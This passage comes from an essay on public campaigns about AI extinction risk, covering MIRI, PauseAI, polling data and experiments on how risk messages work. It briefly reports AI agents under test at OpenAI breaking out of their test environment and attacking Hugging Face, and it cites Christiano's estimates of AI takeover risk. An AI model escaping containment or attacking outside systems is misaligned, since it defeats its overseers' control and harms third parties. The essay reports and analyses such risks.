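The 2023 statement warned of extinction but named no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and go on building the technology. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote his explanation that the alarm bells were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Yudkowsky had been writing since 1999 about the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system without prompting a response from the United Nations. Guterres was responding to the people who signed, and he had also seen what they were worried about, because ChatGPT was six months old by then.

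PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is closer to the public movement Hibbard had wanted. Its volunteers protest outside AI companies and ask for a treaty to pause training of the most powerful models. They sound as urgent as the Singularitarians did, but PauseAI accepts anyone willing to protest, whereas Yudkowsky screened applicants for intelligence and money.

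MIRI changed course most sharply. In a March 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. MIRI then made public communication one of its main activities. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argues for an international ban on superintelligence.

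Yudkowsky is at least as apocalyptic now as he was in 1999, but he has reversed almost everything else. He once hoped that a few programmers would finish the AI before politicians noticed, and he now wants politicians to stop its development. The book's title also goes against his advice to writers in 2000 to offer hope before discussing the danger.

The Future of Life Institute took a more sober tone in its October 2025 statement. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is close to what Hibbard demanded in 2003. Extinction came last in the statement's list of dangers, which started with people losing their economic value. The more than 100,000 signatories would be hard to mistake for a Californian cult, since they included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua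 Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

The most recent warning came from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, who gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series on AI safety, in November 2026. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within six to 18 months.

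A date that close recalls the nanowar timetables of 1999, but Christiano was more careful with his numbers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he called any figure a subjective opinion. He compared the odds to a coin flip only on the assumption that companies build AI as fast as they can, and he hoped for much better odds. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He had become more worried since, but a listener who heard only "high risk" could easily have imagined a number far above 15%.

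Christiano could also point to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents this as an early version of a takeover attempt, by agents that lacked the ambition to attempt a full takeover. Christiano wants companies to slow down now and asks for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. If so, the argument had hardly changed in ten years, although the evidence and his own standing were very different.

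### Preparing for it now

None of these campaigns tells people how to survive, though a few prominent individuals have described their own preparations. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. One of the disasters he mentioned was an AI that attacks people. In 2023 he told an interviewer that no such shelter would help if advanced AI went wrong.

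Den Otter wanted to get rich in order to survive, whereas Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. Someone who expects no survivors has no reason to save, but he will be badly off in old age if he is wrong.

People who work in AI made these remarks to reporters, and the remarks don't show how many others have stockpiled supplies or stopped saving money.

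### What people tell pollsters

In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and found that about 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Pollsters asked similar questions in 2026 and got very different answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of voters for the magazine *The Argument*. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) summarises a *Politico* poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third.

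| Poll | Respondents | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico*, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

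Much of the spread probably comes from the wording of the questions, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely. People may also be thinking of different dangers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents doing it on their own, so many of the 73% may not have had in mind the danger Vinge warned about.

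Few people who fear that AI will cause human extinction act on that fear politically. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see it affecting their own lives. Some voters may also expect extinction to come long after their own deaths, or doubt that any politician could prevent it.

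Others hold beliefs that are hard to reconcile with the fear. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in late October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, about 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025).

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% eight months later. During those months, ChatGPT became widely known and OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute also published a letter asking for a six-month pause, Hinton left Google to talk about the danger, and the Center for AI Safety issued its statement. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these events, so campaigners could easily use it to credit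 the rise to their own work.

The figure then hardly changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. If the warnings of 2023 or better AI caused the jump, the warnings of 2025 and the much better AI of 2026 might have been expected to raise the figure further. Perhaps nearly everyone inclined to worry was already worried by the summer of 2023, or perhaps a question about daily life is a poor way to detect a fear of extinction.

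Comparing groups is more informative. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI and could hear the same warnings, so neither the advances nor the warnings alone can explain the difference. Party politics may explain part of it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. Whether the campaigns appear to have worked depends on which group one examines.

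The claim that survival language discredited the subject has the same weakness. The advocates adopted a calmer tone in the same years that AI improved, so the growing respect for their subject is equally consistent with tone having mattered or hardly mattered.

### Tests of wording

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can show different texts to similar people at the same time. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest such study, with three experiments conducted in 2024 on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. A control group read nothing.

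The frightening headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent support for critics' long-standing complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. In one experiment the headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

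Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans three articles about catastrophic risk and surveyed them before and after. Afterward, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the danger closest to the one Vinge described.

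In the main part of their study, more than 700 other participants read neutral articles about AI that either described the software as if it were a person or used plainer terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues concluded that readers respond more to what a text claims than to how it is worded. This offers some reassurance to advocates who worry about tone, but the study varied only one feature of style and did not test the language of crusades or holiness.

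The frightening articles did make readers more inclined to describe a chatbot as if it were a person. This matters for public understanding as well as alarm, because the argument that AI could be dangerous if it has the wrong goals doesn't depend on it having human motives.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested a live audience. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about his book, and Greg Kestin, a physicist there, put objections to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 filled in a survey both before and after:

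- The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%.
- The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from broad ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so the median could only jump from one range to the next.
- Most people, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer. Of those who did, 29 went up and six went down.
- Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down.

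So a blunt warning can persuade newcomers who turn up to hear it. But people who attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was also no control group, some people may have felt they should raise their answer after the talk, and Soares was assessing the effect of his own speech.

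Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found much less support for the language of survival in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst, behind those about mental health, inequality and weapons of mass destruction.

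Trippenbach and colleagues explain this result partly by people's reluctance to think about death, and they suspect that a title as stark as Yudkowsky and Soares's makes readers defensive. Their test can't show that, because participants had to choose among messages. A message about extinction could finish last and still persuade people more than no message at all. The researchers also work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, and they were choosing a strategy. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, but they rightly point out that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while nobody had seen an AI do anything comparable.

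By the summer of 2026 there was at least a small example of AI danger, the Hugging Face attack. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The first script, in July, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack, which most participants had never heard of. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to both sides, and many were horrified.

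The groups were probably small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script as well, so the result is only suggestive. It fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The signatures that impressed Guterres may be much less persuasive to a voter who thinks the signatories are the problem. The participants also started talking about *Terminator* and *I, Robot*, partly because the August script had mentioned Hollywood. Emerson had hoped in 2004 that a film would help people understand the danger. In 2026 a real incident made the films seem relevant, but people could see that relevance without understanding how the agents had gone wrong.

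Early advocates also relied on near dates to create urgency. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of predicted dates on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that AI able to replace human workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. Only the group that read 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because the nearer dates seemed implausible. None of the dates changed people's views on policy much. The experiment concerned job loss rather than death, but the result suggests that a deadline may not rouse the public by itself.

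None of these experiments tests whether apocalyptic advocacy discredits a subject, and the evidence that it does is mostly testimony like Selman's. To test this, researchers would have to show some people an extravagant version of the argument from an obscure source, then check whether they took a sober version less seriously than people who had seen only the sober one. Some of the old suspicion certainly persisted after Hinton and Bengio began making claims about AI catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

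How much a campaign needs to talk about extinction depends on its goal. In the July tests, people supported all six policies Engagious put to them, including safety tests and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people wanted development to slow, but very few wanted it to stop completely. A campaign for standards can talk about jobs and children without mentioning extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid a machine that nobody has built yet, and they could hardly make that case without saying what they think it would do.
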